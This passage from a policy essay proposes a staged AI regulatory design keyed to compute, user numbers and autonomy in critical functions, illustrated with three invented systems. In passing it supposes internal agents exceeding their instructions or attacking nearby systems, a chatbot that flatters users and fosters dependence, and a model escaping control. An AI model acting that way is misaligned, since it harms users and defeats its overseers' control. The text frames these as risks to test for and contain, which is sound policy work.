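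Developers would have to test any model that was large or that many people used, whatever the tests might find. This partly answers Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection to capability triggers. A developer could still test carelessly to avoid a bad result, so outside testers would need access to the model.

The list of critical functions has to be short. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required impact assessments for AI that could materially affect people's access to jobs or services. On their reading, an employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed one, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. To avoid this, the design covers only systems that make a final decision or act without a person's approval. Inspectors would have to check that the person reviews each decision before approving it, which a nurse who clicks "yes"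 400 times a shift is not doing.

The sector assessments would change specific duties. For example, the public body might find that hospitals take three months to repair serious software flaws. The regulator could then require developers to give hospitals' security teams and software suppliers three months' early access to a model with strong hacking skills. If hospitals cut the delay to three weeks, the regulator could shorten the early access period.

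### Three invented systems

A developer has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Only 400 of its staff use the model, but its agents can change code, install software and start new machines anywhere on the company's network.

A 10^25 FLOP rule easily covers this model, but treats it the same as an equally large model on an isolated computer. The EU AI Act's rules might not apply, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. California's law goes further. Large developers must send the state's emergency office the results of catastrophic-risk assessments every three months, or on another schedule they specify, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*.

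Under the staged design, the developer would notify the regulator before training and report the agents' permissions from the first day of internal use. Testers would check whether the agents exceed their instructions or attack nearby systems. The agents would have to work in isolation until the results were in. The developer could reduce its duties by withdrawing permissions.

The next system is a companion chatbot, which people talk to as they would to a friend. Its developer trained it with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and it has 200 million users, many of them minors. A 10^25 FLOP rule misses it. An entity-based rule might miss it too, because renting the chips for such a training run would cost less than $6 million at the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used.

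In the staged design, the chatbot comes under the rules when its monthly users pass the threshold, probably long before they reach 200 million. Its developer would have to test whether it flatters users, encourages dependence or responds badly to people in distress, with separate tests for minors. At 200 million users, about 300,000 would show signs of suicidal planning or intent if such signs were as common as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT. The public body would assess whether crisis services could cope with the people the chatbot refers to them.

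Lowering the compute threshold in California's law would cover this chatbot but might not impose the right duties. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve certain kinds of event, such as a serious cyberattack, help with weapons or a model escaping control, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. The risk of a chatbot harming thousands of teenagers one at a time would not meet that definition, however much compute was used to train the chatbot.

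The last system triages patients in a hospital's emergency department, deciding how urgently each one needs a doctor, and nobody has to approve its decisions. It was trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU threshold, and has about 30 users, all of them staff, so neither a compute threshold nor a reach threshold would cover it. The staged design does cover it, because it acts in a critical function without approval.

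Suppose the department sees 60,000 patients a year and the model wrongly gives 300 of them, or 0.5 percent, a low priority. If nurses check on everyone in the waiting room and catch 80 percent of these errors, 60 remain. At a second hospital with the same model and patient numbers, but no nurses free to check, all 300 remain. The risk is five times higher there, although the model, its compute and its reach are the same. A hospital would therefore have to test the system in its own department and show that staff could notice errors and take over.

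| System | 10^25 FLOP rule alone | What brings it into the staged design | Main additional duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff-only model, 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Selected, whatever its permissions | Compute | Limit and monitor what its agents can do |
| Companion chatbot, 8 × 10^24 FLOP | Missed | Number of users | Test its behaviour with minors and people in distress |
| Triage model, 5 × 10^24 FLOP | Missed | Permission to act in a critical function | Test it on site and keep staff able to take over |

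Each example shows a different weakness of compute as a trigger, so two misses out of three is not an estimate of how often a compute rule would fail in practice. The gap is also narrower in the EU than the table suggests, because the AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage. The hospital system should therefore come under the Act's high-risk rules when they take effect, whatever its compute.

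### Objections to the staged design

A developer could object to having more duties because of weaknesses it doesn't control, such as hospitals neglecting their software. The chemical rules can similarly increase a plant's duties when somebody builds a house nearby. It is fair to expect people who create a hazard to take account of their surroundings. But a government that can respond to weak hospitals by giving AI developers more duties has less reason to improve the hospitals. The public body should therefore publish its assessments and say what the government itself will do about each weakness. It should also change only duties that a developer can carry out, such as giving defenders early access or slowing a release.

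A company can often predict a model's reach before release. When OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT, it already knew how many people used the service. The regulator could count an existing product's users as the expected reach of any model the company plans to put into it. A new product has no existing users to count, but monthly reports would show its growth much sooner than the DSA process did for ChatGPT. Neither method works for a model with public weights, because the developer can't withdraw it if too many people start using it. The developer should have to test such a model before release as if anyone might use it.

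Combining several measures into one score could also lead to disputes, since every company would have a reason to argue about the weights, and banks have shown how easily a company near a boundary can adjust its figures. The staged design avoids this by keeping the conditions separate. However, a model that falls just below every threshold, such as one with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and slightly too few users, might be more dangerous than one that barely passes a single threshold. The regulator could still designate such a model after a warning from experts, as the Commission can under the AI Act. This discretion makes the law less certain, so the regulator should use it only as a last resort and publish its reasons.

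The most serious objection is that triggers based on testing and use may come too late. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that dangerous properties, if they arise, will often arise during training, when they are hardest to measure. Planned compute is the only measure in the design that is available by then, so the duties to secure the weights and isolate the model should begin with the compute notification. Small models would still be unsupervised during development. That is probably acceptable for most of them, but less so for specialised biological tools, which would need their own rule.

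Finally, the design would be hard for regulators to run. Röttger and colleagues warn that adding reach to the criteria could draw attention away from the most dangerous capabilities, and that the authority would need expertise in social harms as well as security. A government short of specialists could start with compute notifications and reports of internal permissions from the largest developers, add user reports once it can process them, and assess hospitals and electricity grids before less critical sectors.

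### Dividing the duties

Each duty should go to whoever can change the factor concerned.

| Who | Hazard | Exposure | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Test the model, add safeguards, secure the weights | Vet users where needed, report internal permissions and user numbers | Give defenders early access and information about the model's weaknesses |
| Deployers (organisations that use a model in their work) | Avoid modifications that weaken safeguards, and retest after fine-tuning | Grant only necessary permissions and report critical uses | Repair systems, keep backups and train staff to take over |
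| Governments | Set the thresholds and check the tests | Add up reports from different companies | Assess sectors, fund weak public services and share intelligence |

Companies that host other developers' models would also have to count users. According to the California report, developers are less transparent about the downstream impact of their models than about any other area. They averaged 15 percent in this area in the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates AI companies.

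Developers and deployers both need to report accidents, since a developer may see a pattern across customers while a hospital sees what happened to a patient. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists a 72-hour deadline under New York's RAISE Act, while California and the EU's code of practice set different deadlines according to severity. The California report recommends compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, with a narrow definition of an accident at first so that important cases aren't missed among trivial ones. It warns that people often fail to report even when the law requires it, so regulators should not take a lack of reports as evidence that a sector can cope.

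Some of the government's work could go to an industry body. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, describes a self-regulatory organisation for AI that officials in the US executive branch were considering. Its rules would bind every frontier developer, subject to appeal to a supervising agency and then to the federal courts. Such a body could set standards for testing models and reporting internal permissions. It would be poorly suited to assessing hospitals or crisis lines, because they would not be members and developers are not responsible for fixing their weaknesses.
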